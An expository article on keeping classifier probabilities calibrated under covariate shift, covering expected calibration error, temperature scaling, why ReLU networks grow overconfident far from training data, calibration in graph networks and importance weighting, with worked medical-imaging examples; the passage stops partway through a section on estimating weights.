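# Calibrated predictive uncertainty under covariate shift: importance weighting, learned feature maps and the causes of overconfidence

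## What calibration means and what changes under covariate shift

A probabilistic classifier takes an input, such as a medical scan, and returns a probability for each possible label, such as "tumour" or "no tumour". It is calibrated when those probabilities match how often the labels turn out to be true. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the way the labels depend on the inputs does not. A model that is calibrated on the data its developers collected can lose its calibration after such a shift. Researchers have proposed several competing ways to prevent or repair this loss.

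In a standard example, developers train a diagnostic model and check its probabilities at one hospital, then install it at another with different patients. *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* describes a model that predicts long hospital stays after aortic repair. Its calibration was close to perfect at the first hospital, but it consistently underestimated risk at the second. A thyroid cancer model overestimated risk instead. According to *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, the external patients had only about 61% as many events as the model predicted. The model still ranked those patients well, with an AUC close to 0.90. AUC is the chance that a random patient with the event receives a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. But a doctor who treats everyone above a 20% risk needs accurate probabilities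 as well as a good ranking.

### Confidence, calibration and how to measure it

Many classifiers are neural networks. For each input x the network computes one real number per label, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

f(x)_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three diagnoses give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model predicts the first diagnosis, and 0.67 is its confidence: the probability it assigns to the label it predicts. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

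P(prediction is right | confidence = c) = c, for every c from 0 to 1.

If a model is calibrated, 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be right. Calibration is defined over many cases, so the outcome for a single patient can't confirm or refute it. Meteorologists were checking forecasts this way a century ago. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts in the 40–49% group, or 53%, so those forecasts were somewhat low.

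Grouping is necessary because confidence is continuous and hardly any two patients receive exactly the same value. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins of confidence, takes the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases. Take 1,000 patients and three bins:

| Confidence bin | Patients | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
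|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.75 | +0.05 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.85 | +0.10 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.075, or 7.5%. The model is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two. Overconfidence is often the more harmful mistake, so Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, also report a one-sided ECE, which counts a bin only if its confidence exceeds its accuracy. In the example, this excludes the lowest bin and gives 0.065.

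The ECE depends on the choice of bins. Merging the two lower bins makes their opposite errors nearly cancel. The merged bin has mean confidence 0.72 and accuracy 0.71, and the ECE falls to 0.055 although no prediction has changed. But if bins are very narrow, each holds too few cases for a reliable estimate of accuracy. Guo et al. and Park et al. both use 15 bins.

With more than two labels, calibration can be defined in several ways. Top-label calibration requires only that the confidence in the predicted label match the accuracy of the prediction. Class-wise calibration requires, for each label separately, that among inputs given the same probability for that label, the label occur with that frequency. Canonical calibration requires that, among all inputs with the same full list of probabilities, the labels occur in exactly those proportions. It is the strictest of these conditions, and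 *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) describes it as infeasible to achieve or verify with as few as four or five labels. (That paper uses "top-label calibration" for a stricter condition, in which the match must hold separately for each predicted label.) The ECE above measures top-label calibration. Most of the evidence on covariate shift also concerns this simplest kind, and Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) note in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that earlier methods for the problem dealt mainly with it.

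### Why a calibrated model can be useless

Suppose that 20% of patients have a disease, and that a model ignores the scan and gives every patient a 20% risk. It always predicts "healthy" with confidence 0.8, and 80% of the patients are healthy, so its ECE is zero even though its predictions don't distinguish patients who have the disease from those who don't.

A decomposition of the squared error, which Park and colleagues take from the meteorologist Allan Murphy, shows what is missing. Let y be the list with a 1 for the true label and 0 for the rest, and let c(x) be the actual label frequencies among inputs that receive the same probabilities as x. Then

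E‖f(x) − y‖² = E‖f(x) − c(x)‖² + 1 − E‖c(x)‖²

The left side is the mean squared error, also known as the Brier score. The first term on the right is the calibration error, and E‖c(x)‖² is the sharpness, which is high when the actual frequencies are near 0 or 1. The formula follows from writing f − y as (f − c) + (c − y) and squaring it. The cross term averages to zero because c is the mean of y within every group of inputs that share the same output. The other squared term, E‖c − y‖², equals 1 − E‖c‖² because y always has length one.

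A model that gives every patient the base rate of 20% has a calibration error of 0 and a sharpness of 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, so its squared error is 0.32. A second model gives a quarter of the patients a risk of 74% and the rest a risk of 2%, and these risks match the observed rates in both groups. Its calibration error is also 0, but its sharpness is about 0.87 and its squared error is about 0.13. Only the second model helps a doctor decide whom to send for a biopsy, because the first gives every patient the same risk.

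The decomposition also shows the limit of what recalibration can do. Silva Filho and colleagues work through an example with ten cases, three labels and a mean squared error of 0.71, of which 0.19 is calibration error and 0.52 is what they call refinement loss (one minus the sharpness). Replacing each output with the frequencies observed for it would remove the 0.19 but leave the 0.52, which comes from giving the same probabilities to cases with different labels. "Sharpness" is also an old name for the refinement loss itself, and in that usage lower is better.

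### Temperature scaling

Neural networks often need recalibration even when the inputs have not changed. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and measured an ECE of 16.53%. A plausible cause, which they do not claim to have proved, is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by raising its confidence. In one of their runs, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the predicted probabilities got worse.

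Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by a single positive number T, the temperature. Developers choose the T that minimises the average of −log(probability given to the true label) on labelled examples held out from training. With T = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.67 to 0.51. The order of the labels stays the same, so the predictions and accuracy don't change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear adjustment of the logits is guaranteed to leave the predictions unchanged. On the CIFAR-100 network, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

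Temperature scaling needs little data because every held-out example helps to determine its one parameter, T. Fitting T is also easy because the loss is convex in 1/T and, as Mattei and Loureiro show, has a unique minimum if the held-out set contains at least one misclassified example. Matrix scaling replaces T with a full linear transformation of the logits, which has 10,100 parameters for 100 categories. When Guo and colleagues fitted these with 5,000 held-out images, the ECE rose to 25.49%. Temperature scaling can also fail on a small sample. If the held-out set happens to contain no errors, the best fit pushes T towards zero and every confidence towards 1. Requiring T to be at least 1 prevents this.

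Temperature scaling adjusts all labels with a single number, so it cannot raise the confidence for one label while lowering it for another. Vector scaling uses a separate factor for each label. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) cites earlier results in which temperature scaling did better than vector scaling on top-label calibration but worse on per-class calibration.

The more serious limit is that Guo and colleagues explicitly assume the training, held-out and test data all come from the same distribution. T is the right correction for inputs like those in the held-out set, but other inputs may need a different value. Medical papers often report a closely related quantity, the calibration slope, which is the factor by which a model's log-odds would have to be multiplied to fit the observed outcomes. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. The thyroid cancer model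 had a slope of 0.304 on the external patients, which corresponds to a temperature of about 3.3 if we ignore the intercept that such analyses also fit. But the researchers could calculate this slope only because they knew those patients' outcomes.

### Which part of the distribution changes

Let p be the source distribution, from which the labelled training and calibration data come, and q the target distribution, which the model meets in deployment. Each joint distribution factors into two parts, p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x), and covariate shift changes only one of them:

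q(x) ≠ p(x), but q(y | x) = p(y | x).

In the hospital example, the second hospital may see older patients, but a patient with a given scan and age has the same probability of a tumour at either hospital. The labels from the first hospital are therefore still valid evidence about the second, although they come from a different mix of patients.

Under label shift, the frequency of each label changes but the distribution of inputs with that label does not, so q(y) ≠ p(y) but q(x | y) = p(x | y). For example, a disease may be rarer at a second hospital but look the same on a scan. This does change the probability of disease given the scan. Suppose a certain shadow is nine times as likely in patients with the disease as in patients without it. If half of all patients at the first hospital have the disease, a patient there with the shadow has it with probability 0.9. If one in ten patients at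 the second hospital has it, the probability is 0.5. A model that learned to predict 0.9 at the first hospital would be badly overconfident at the second.

The relation between input and label can also change directly, so that q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x) for reasons other than prevalence. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give the example of health centres that grade the same images by different scales. The model for hospital stays may be another case. Its developers suggest that patients stayed longer at the second hospital partly because its care pathways and discharge policies were different. If so, two identical patients would have had different outcomes at the two hospitals, and it would be wrong to call the model's failure covariate shift.

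The kind of shift a new hospital brings is not always obvious. Castro and colleagues recommend asking whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. When a radiologist outlines a tumour on a scan, the image causes the label, and a new patient population tends to produce covariate shift. When a biopsy establishes skin cancer, the disease causes the appearance of the skin, and a new population may well produce label shift. New scanners are harder to classify. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists them among the common causes of covariate shift, but Castro and colleagues put them in a separate category because a new scanner changes how the same anatomy appears in the image.

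Evidence that the inputs differ does not show whether the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed. *Early individualized risk prediction using clinical data for children* describes dengue models trained on Vietnamese patients and tested on Thai ones. A model built to tell the two groups apart scored 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, so the patients clearly differed, and the risk predictions for the Thai children were too extreme. But the difference in case mix cannot show whether the same symptoms carried the same risk in both countries.

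### What data are available

The importance weight of an input, w(x) = q(x)/p(x), is how many times more common that input is in the target than in the source. Researchers can estimate it from unlabelled inputs. Overlap means that every input possible in the target is also possible in the source, and its strict form also puts an upper bound on the weights. Without overlap, some target inputs have no labelled counterpart.

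In the usual setting, called unsupervised domain adaptation, researchers have labelled examples from the source but only unlabelled inputs from the target. The hospital example fits this setting well, since scans accumulate from the first day and confirmed diagnoses arrive slowly or never. Without those diagnoses, nobody at the second hospital can compute the ECE there or refit the temperature. To measure calibration on the target, experimenters choose a target dataset that does have labels, hide them from the method, and use them only to score the result. Dong and colleagues did this with images of digits, after calibrating a classifier on two source collections. The ECE was 1.54% on the source and 16.2% on a third collection that served as the target.

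## How a calibrated model becomes overconfident on new inputs

Dong and colleagues measured a rise in ECE from 1.54% to 16.2% on digits. This could have happened because the target contains familiar kinds of input in new proportions, because it contains inputs so unlike the training data that the network has to extrapolate, or both. The two causes need separate explanations. A changed mix can ruin calibration even if every target input resembles many source inputs.

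### A changed mix of familiar inputs

Suppose that a model with two labels gives confidence 0.90 to two types of scan, A and B. It is right on 95% of the A scans and 70% of the B scans. At the first hospital 80% of these scans are of type A, so its accuracy is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90

and the model is calibrated. At the second hospital only 20% are of type A. The accuracy there is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.75, while the confidence is still 0.90. The model is now overconfident by 15 percentage points, although its accuracy on each type is the same as before.

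The reverse change makes the model underconfident. A model calibrated at the second hospital gives both types a confidence of 0.75, but at the first hospital it is right 90% of the time. Covariate shift can therefore cause either overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on whether the target has more of the inputs on which the model's accuracy is below its confidence or more of those on which it is above.

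Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, produced underconfidence with artificial data. They drew source and target inputs from two Gaussian distributions of different shape and labelled both by the same rule. They then trained a small network and recalibrated it, both on source data, using isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing function from the model's outputs to the observed frequencies. Among inputs with a predicted probability between 0.7 and 0.8, 70–80% of those from the source had the positive label, as calibration requires, but nearly all of those from the target did.

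Pampari and Ermon point out that a network that had learned the true relation between input and label would have been calibrated on both. In the A/B example, such a model would assign confidences of 0.95 to A and 0.70 to B, and it would stay calibrated under any mix of the two. By contrast, the model that gives every patient the base rate of 20% loses its calibration wherever a different patient mix changes the rate of disease.

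The same distinction determines when a result from medical statistics holds. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) states that a perfectly calibrated model that predicts a later outcome from a patient's present characteristics stays perfectly calibrated when the mix of patients changes. This is true if the predicted risk equals the true risk for every patient, or if each predicted risk belongs to only one kind of patient, as in the paper's simulation, where the model has a single input. It is false for the A/B model, which is calibrated only on average over the scans that share a confidence.

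### How large the hidden differences are

Let a(x) be the probability that the model's prediction for input x is right, and let w(x) be the importance weight. If overlap holds, the target accuracy at confidence c is the weighted source average E(w·a | c) / E(w | c). Subtracting the source accuracy E(a | c) gives

target accuracy − source accuracy = Cov(w, a | c) / E(w | c),

where the covariance and the averages are over source inputs with confidence c. In the example, the weights are 0.25 for A and 4 for B, their mean is 1, and the covariance is −0.15. A changed mix does harm only if inputs with the same confidence differ in accuracy, if they also differ in weight, and if the two differences are correlated.

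The spread of a(x) within a confidence level is called the grouping loss. Under squared error, it is the average variance of the true probability among inputs with the same output. In the A/B example, it is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.20² = 0.01. The ECE does not measure the refinement loss, which consists of the grouping loss and the loss from randomness that no model could remove.

*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) estimates a lower bound on the grouping loss in real networks. The method sorts predictions into bins by confidence. It uses half of the data to split each bin into regions based on the network's internal features, choosing the split that best separates right predictions from wrong ones, and the other half to compare the regions' accuracy. The estimate is a lower bound because it misses differences in accuracy within each region.

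They applied the method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet-1K images, but most of the networks had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of the categories in renditions such as paintings, toys and tattoos. After isotonic regression on ImageNet-R images, one network, ConvNeXt Tiny, was calibrated overall but strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in the other. The regions seemed to reflect how realistic an image was, or which kind of rendition it showed. Similarly, for a language model that classified questions by topic, they detected grouping loss on five topics absent from its training and none on the five it had trained on.

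However, a low grouping loss on the source is only weak evidence that the model will stay calibrated on new inputs, because a rare type of input contributes little to it. If B made up 1% of the source scans instead of 20%, the grouping loss would be only about 0.0006. The accuracy at that confidence would be about 0.95 on the source but would fall to 0.825 at a hospital where half the scans were of type B.

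### When calibration carries over

Dong and colleagues give the exact condition under which a shift leaves calibration intact. Write f(x) for the model's full list of probabilities and P(k | x) for the true probability of label k, which is the same in source and target under covariate shift. Their expectation consistency theorem says that, for each label k and each output s,

p(k | f(x) = s) = q(k | f(x) = s)

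if and only if

E_p[P(k | x) | f(x) = s] = E_q[P(k | x) | f(x) = s].

A given output corresponds to the same label frequencies in both distributions exactly when the inputs that receive this output have the same average true label probability in both.

The proof takes two steps. By the law of total probability,

p(k | s) = ∫ P(k | x, s) p(x | s) dx = ∫ P(k | x) p(x | s) dx.

The output s drops out of the first factor because x determines it. The same calculation for the target gives q(k | s) = ∫ P(k | x) q(x | s) dx, with the same P(k | x). Each side of the first equation in the theorem therefore equals the corresponding side of the second.

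The same argument works for top-label calibration if we replace the full output with the confidence, and P(k | x) with the probability that the prediction is correct. The A/B model violates the condition in this version because its average accuracy at confidence 0.90 is 0.90 in one hospital and 0.75 in the other.

The condition is weaker than requiring p(x) = q(x), as Dong and colleagues show with a symmetric example that has two labels and a single number x as input. Source inputs are normally distributed with mean −0.5 and target inputs with mean +0.5, both with variance 1. The true probability of the first label is 1 − 0.5|x|, and the model's output for it is 1 − 0.25x². (These are valid probabilities only for x between −2 and 2, so the example needs inputs restricted to that range.) The model outputs 0.75 at both x = −1 and x = 1. Of the inputs with this output, 73% are at −1 in the source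 and 73% are at +1 in the target. The true probability is 0.5 at both points, so the first label's frequency among these inputs is 0.5 in both the source and the target.

The model in this example is badly calibrated, since it outputs 0.75 where the right value is 0.5, and the shift doesn't change that error. The theorem concerns whether the relation between output and label frequency stays the same under the shift, however well or badly calibrated the model is. Even if the relation stays the same, the ECE can change, because it also depends on how many predictions fall at each confidence. Suppose a model is calibrated at confidence 0.6 and overconfident by 10 points at 0.9. Its ECE is 5% if half its predictions are at 0.9 and the rest are at 0.6, and it rises to 9% if the share at 0.9 grows to nine-tenths.

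The condition involves the true label probabilities, so unlabelled target inputs alone are not enough to check it. Dong and colleagues estimate these probabilities with an extra classifier and turn the condition into a training loss.

### Extrapolation away from the training data

The second mechanism comes from the shape of the functions that many networks compute. A ReLU network applies max(0, u) between its layers. This function is linear on each side of zero, so the network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

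For an input x, the points tx form a ray from the origin as t increases from 0. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one cannot return to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, each logit changes linearly with t, and so does the gap between any two logits.

With two labels, the confidence depends only on this gap. If the gap is 0.5t, the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−0.5t)). At t = 2 this is 0.73, and at t = 20 it is above 0.9999. The network may have had no training example anywhere near t = 20. Temperature scaling with T = 2 changes the gap to 0.25t, with these results:

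| t | Confidence with T = 1 | Confidence with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.622 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.924 |
| 20 | 0.99995 | 0.993 |
| 40 | above 0.99999 | 0.99995 |

The temperature only doubles the distance at which the network reaches a given confidence. It lowers the confidence noticeably at t = 2, where the data may be plentiful and the original confidence correct, but hardly at all at t = 20. A larger T would move the overconfidence further out, but it would also lower the confidence near the data even more.

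Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in general. Their theorem covers networks built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, with ReLU or its "leaky" variant between layers and with average or max pooling. In region l the logits are V_l x + a_l, where V_l is a matrix with one row per label. The theorem assumes that no V_l has two identical rows. Then for almost every input x there is a label k such that

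softmax probability of k at αx → 1 as α → ∞.

"Almost every" excludes only the directions in which two labels' logits tie for the fastest growth. The assumption about rows rules out a region in which two logits change in exactly the same way, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. The proof depends on the ray's final region, where the logit of the label whose row has the largest inner product with x rises relative to every other logit at a constant rate. The gaps grow without limit, so that label's softmax probability approaches 1. The same argument holds when all the logits are divided by a fixed T.

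The paper states that the theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without bound. Image pixels lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. It is more directly relevant to measurements without a fixed upper limit, such as blood concentrations. To see how much this restriction matters, Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), 8.1 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) and 28.1 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They then projected the scaled images back into the permitted range, and these networks still gave at least 98.7% of them a confidence above 95%. Networks can therefore be highly confident on meaningless inputs within the bounds too, at least when an experimenter has altered the inputs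 to raise confidence.

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) applies an optimal temperature, chosen by the procedure of Guo and colleagues, to a network on a two-dimensional toy problem. The network remains highly confident over most of the region outside the data.

Other architectures behave differently. Hein and colleagues also analyse radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bell-shaped bumps centred on the training points. Far from all the training points the bumps vanish, so the logits become equal and each of K labels receives a probability close to 1/K. Layer normalisation, a more common component, rescales the activations inside a network to keep their overall size fixed. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that a single such layer keeps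 the expected output bounded for every input and every training set. Without it, the expected output grows without limit for some training sets. Their proofs concern infinitely wide networks trained on squared error to predict a number. In their experiments with small networks, those without the layer continued the local trend at the edge of the data, while those with it levelled off.

Layer normalisation removes the unlimited growth in the theorem of Hein and colleagues, but the output could still level off at a value that makes the model far too confident. If the gap between two logits levelled off at 10, for example, the confidence would be 0.99995.

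### Whether real images trigger it

Some evidence suggests that networks become less confident on unfamiliar images. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight image and text datasets and tested them on increasingly different inputs, including blurred or noisy photographs, sketches and reviews by other users. To measure the size of each shift, they trained a small classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. The easier the two were to separate, the closer the networks' outputs came to a constant, which was approximately the best prediction possible without seeing the input. In classification, this is the frequency of each label in the training data, which is usually a cautious forecast.

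Kang and colleagues trace the shift toward the cautious prediction to the network's later layers. The weights of a trained network respond mainly to the few directions in which the training inputs vary. Unfamiliar inputs have a smaller component along these directions, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer. This leaves the contribution of the constants (biases) in each layer, which add up to roughly the cautious prediction. They report exceptions, such as images altered to mislead the network, and do not claim to know exactly when the pattern holds.

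Both findings can be true because they describe different ways of moving away from the data. Scaling up an input makes the signal inside a ReLU network larger, while the corruptions and style changes that Kang and colleagues tested made it smaller. Photographs from a new camera or hospital are probably closer to the second case, so the theorem about ReLU networks is little help in predicting how confident a model will be on them.

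A model can become overconfident even as its confidence falls, because its accuracy may fall faster. Kang and colleagues saw outputs drift towards a constant prediction on test sets including ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of the ImageNet categories. Dong and colleagues tested a different network, a large vision transformer, on the same sketches, and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 1.47% on photographs to 55.8% on sketches. Overconfidence is a much more likely explanation than underconfidence, which would require the network to be right on more than half the sketches while giving its predictions almost no confidence.

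### Why recalibrating on source data repairs neither

A recalibration method such as temperature scaling receives only the model's output. In the A/B example, it treats both types the same way because the model gives both a confidence of 0.90. On the source, 90% of these predictions are right, so the best temperature is 1. On the target, the best temperature is 2, which halves the log odds. This reduces the odds from 9:1 to 3:1 and the confidence from 0.90 to 0.75. More source labels would not correct the temperature for the target, because they would only make the estimate of 1 more precise.

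Even the right temperature for the target would not remove the cause of the overconfidence. With T = 2, the model assigns the same confidence, 0.75, to A scans, on which it is right 95% of the time, and to B scans, on which it is right 70% of the time. It would be calibrated at the second hospital but could be miscalibrated at a third.

Held-out source examples lie in the same region as the training data, so they can't be used to determine how confident the model should be when it extrapolates to t = 20. For a ReLU network on unbounded inputs, no fixed temperature would be large enough to prevent overconfidence everywhere.

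In Dong and colleagues' digit experiments, temperature scaling on source data reduced calibration error on the target only slightly. They trained three networks on two collections of handwritten digits and tested them on photographs of house numbers. Temperature scaling on the source changed the target ECE from 61.9% to 61.3% for the first network, from 68.2% to 68.1% for the second and from 80.8% to 77.2% for the third. Calibration with target labels brought all three to about 1% or less. In Pampari and Ermon's artificial example, recalibrating on the source could worsen calibration on the target. Ovadia and colleagues had already reported in a 2019 benchmark that standard corrections degrade under shift.

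### When shift breaks the calibration of graph networks

In *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, Bahi (2026) derives a formula for the size and direction of the calibration error in one simple kind of network. A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as the members of a social network, by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. The relevant property is the graph's homophily h, the probability that an edge joins two nodes with the same label. At h = 1, all neighbours share a label. With two equally common labels, h = 0.5 means a neighbour's label gives no information about the node's own label.

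The analysis assumes two labels, Gaussian features, many neighbours per node and a linear classifier that is calibrated on the source graph. A node's logit then has a normal distribution with mean m or −m, depending on its label, and variance s². If the logit has size t, the confidence is σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). By Bayes' rule, the probability that the prediction is right is σ(κt), with κ = 2m/s². The number κ is a calibration slope: the model is overconfident below 1 and underconfident above it, and the temperature 1/κ corrects it exactly. For a source graph with homophily h_s and a target graph with homophily h_t,

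κ = (2h_t − 1)(1 + 4h_s(1 − h_s)ρ) / [(2h_s − 1)(1 + 4h_t(1 − h_t)ρ)],

where ρ is the signal-to-noise ratio of the features. With h_s = 0.8 and ρ = 1, a target with h_t = 0.6 has κ = 0.28. Predictions with confidence 0.90 are then right only 65% of the time. A target with h_t = 0.9 has κ = 1.61, and the same predictions are right 97% of the time.

In simulations with h_s = 0.8 and ρ = 1, the ECE rose from 0.4% on the source to as much as 25% as the target's homophily moved away from the source's. Using the temperature 1/κ reduced it to 2% or less. Over a wider range of settings, the predicted temperature correlated at 0.99 with the best temperature Bahi could fit using target labels.

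Neither kind of shift in the study is strictly a covariate shift. When the homophily changes, the same average over a node's neighbours implies a different label probability. Bahi calls the other kind, in which the target features contain extra noise, a covariate shift. But noisier features are less informative about the label, so the probability of a label given the observed features changes here too. This explains why Bahi can prove that added noise always causes overconfidence, whereas a true covariate shift, as in the A/B example, can cause either overconfidence or underconfidence.

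Bahi then added noise to the features of five public graph datasets and measured the ECE of a classifier under four treatments:

| Graph | Homophily | No correction | Source temperature | Label-free temperature | Temperature from target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | 0.05 | 14.5% | 20.6% | 20.0% | 2.2% |
| amazon-ratings | 0.38 | 8.5% | 7.5% | 43.2% | 2.4% |
| tolokers | 0.59 | 13.2% | 5.2% | 16.8% | 1.5% |
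| minesweeper | 0.68 | 12.3% | 7.2% | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| questions | 0.84 | 2.4% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 0.7% |

One temperature fitted with target labels was enough on every graph. A temperature fitted on the source reduced the error on four of the five graphs and matched the target temperature on one, which is better than the paper's discussion suggests. A source temperature can help under shift if the classifier was already overconfident on the source, because it removes that part of the error. On minesweeper, for example, the classifier's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 7 points before Bahi added any noise.

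On roman-empire, the classifier was 7 points underconfident on the source data and 57 points overconfident at the strongest noise. (The paper's text says the gap never changes sign, which these figures contradict.) This reversal probably explains why the source temperature made calibration worse there, since it raised confidence to correct the underconfidence on the source data when the shifted data required lower confidence.

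Bahi's own method chooses the label-free temperature by estimating the accuracy on the target without labels and making the average confidence equal to this estimate. The estimate combines the share of predictions above a confidence threshold with the agreement among predictions on slightly altered copies of the graph. On artificial graphs with noisy features, the method cut the ECE to 10.0%, compared with 19.1% for the source temperature. On all five public datasets, the ECE was higher with the method than with no correction. The method did worst on amazon-ratings, where it estimated an accuracy of 81% but the true accuracy was 38%.

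## The case for reweighting labelled training data

Importance weighting adjusts the mix of patients in the labelled source data to match the target population. Developers weight each example by w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where q is the target density and p is the source density, so an input that is four times as common in the target counts four times. They can use the weights to estimate a model's accuracy, to train the model or to recalibrate it. The argument for weighting is stronger for recalibration than for training.

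### The weighting identity

Let g(x, y) be any number computed from an input and its label, such as a model's loss on that example, or 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The goal is its average over the target. With discrete inputs, this is

E_q[g(x, y)] = Σ_x Σ_y g(x, y) q(y | x) q(x).

Under covariate shift we can replace q(y | x) with p(y | x), and the sum becomes

Σ_x Σ_y g(x, y) p(y | x) q(x).

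Overlap ensures that p(x) is above zero wherever q(x) is, so we can write q(x) as w(x) p(x) for every input in the sum:

Σ_x Σ_y g(x, y) p(y | x) w(x) p(x) = E_p[w(x) g(x, y)].

The right side contains only source examples and their weights, so estimating it requires no target labels. If the first assumption fails, the source labels are wrong for the target, and no choice of w(x) corrects them in general. If the second fails, some target inputs have no source examples to reweight, and the weighted average omits them without any indication. Setting g = 1 gives E_p[w(x)] = 1, which is a quick check on estimated weights.

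In the A/B example, the weights are 0.25 for type A and 4 for type B. Suppose the first hospital has 1,000 labelled scans. The model is right on 760 of the 800 A scans and 140 of the 200 B scans. The weighted accuracy is

(760 × 0.25 + 140 × 4) / (800 × 0.25 + 200 × 4) = 750/1,000 = 0.75,

which is the model's accuracy at the second hospital.

This estimate is less precise than one that weights all 1,000 labels equally, because 200 of them carry most of the weight. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision. Here it is 1,000²/(800 × 0.25² + 200 × 4²), or about 308.

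### When weighting improves a fitted model

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows that training on the weighted loss is right only for some models, even though the identity makes its average equal to the target loss. A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation between input and label. If the model is misspecified and the sample is large, the best weight is the density ratio q(x)/p(x). If the model is correctly specified, it is best to weight every example equally, which is ordinary maximum likelihood. For moderate samples, the best weight falls between these two.

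The A/B scans illustrate both cases. A model that must give both types the same probability of a correct prediction cannot represent the true values, 0.95 and 0.70, so its best single value depends on the mix of types. It gives 0.90 when fitted without weights and 0.75 when fitted with them, and 0.75 is correct on average at the second hospital. A model with a separate probability for each type learns 0.95 and 0.70 with or without weights.

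Now suppose that the accuracy is 0.90 on both types, so that the model with a single probability is correct. Both fits converge to 0.90, so weighting corrects nothing, and with 1,000 labels it nearly doubles the standard error, from about 0.009 to 0.017.

A short argument in *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024), a set of Columbia University slides, explains why a correct model needs no weights. Let θ* be the true parameters and θ any others. At every input x,

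E[log p_θ*(y | x)] − E[log p_θ(y | x)] = KL(p_θ*(· | x) ‖ p_θ(· | x)) ≥ 0,

where the averages are over the true labels at x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that is never negative. Since θ* is best at each input separately, it is best under every mix of inputs.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended this result to finite samples and to all possible methods. They proved that, for a broad class of correctly specified models, the target loss of unweighted maximum likelihood exceeds the minimum by an amount of order

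Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n,

up to a logarithmic factor. Here n is the number of source labels, and I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how strongly source and target examples constrain the parameters. Without a shift, the trace is just the number of parameters. For a line through the origin with one slope to estimate, it is the average of x² in the target divided by the average in the source, so doubling the spread of the inputs quadruples the error. No method can do better than this rate in the worst case, except by a constant factor. The result does not even need bounded weights. When the model is misspecified, by contrast, weighted maximum likelihood is optimal in certain worst cases, provided that the weights are bounded.

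Ge and colleagues suggest that large modern models are expressive enough to be almost correctly specified. This is a serious argument against weighting the training loss of a large network, but it is less persuasive against weighting in recalibration, because a calibrator with one parameter is far from expressive. It cannot represent the truth when the network's accuracy differs among scans to which it assigns the same confidence.

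### Estimating the weights

In practice, nobody knows p(x) or q(x). Estimating each density separately is hard for images or long medical records, so most methods estimate the ratio directly.

A common method uses a domain discriminator, a classifier trained to tell target inputs from source inputs. Pool the two sets of inputs, and let ρ be the share that comes from the target. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x in the pool comes from the target is

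c(x) = ρ q(x) / [ρ q(x) + (1 − ρ) p(x)].

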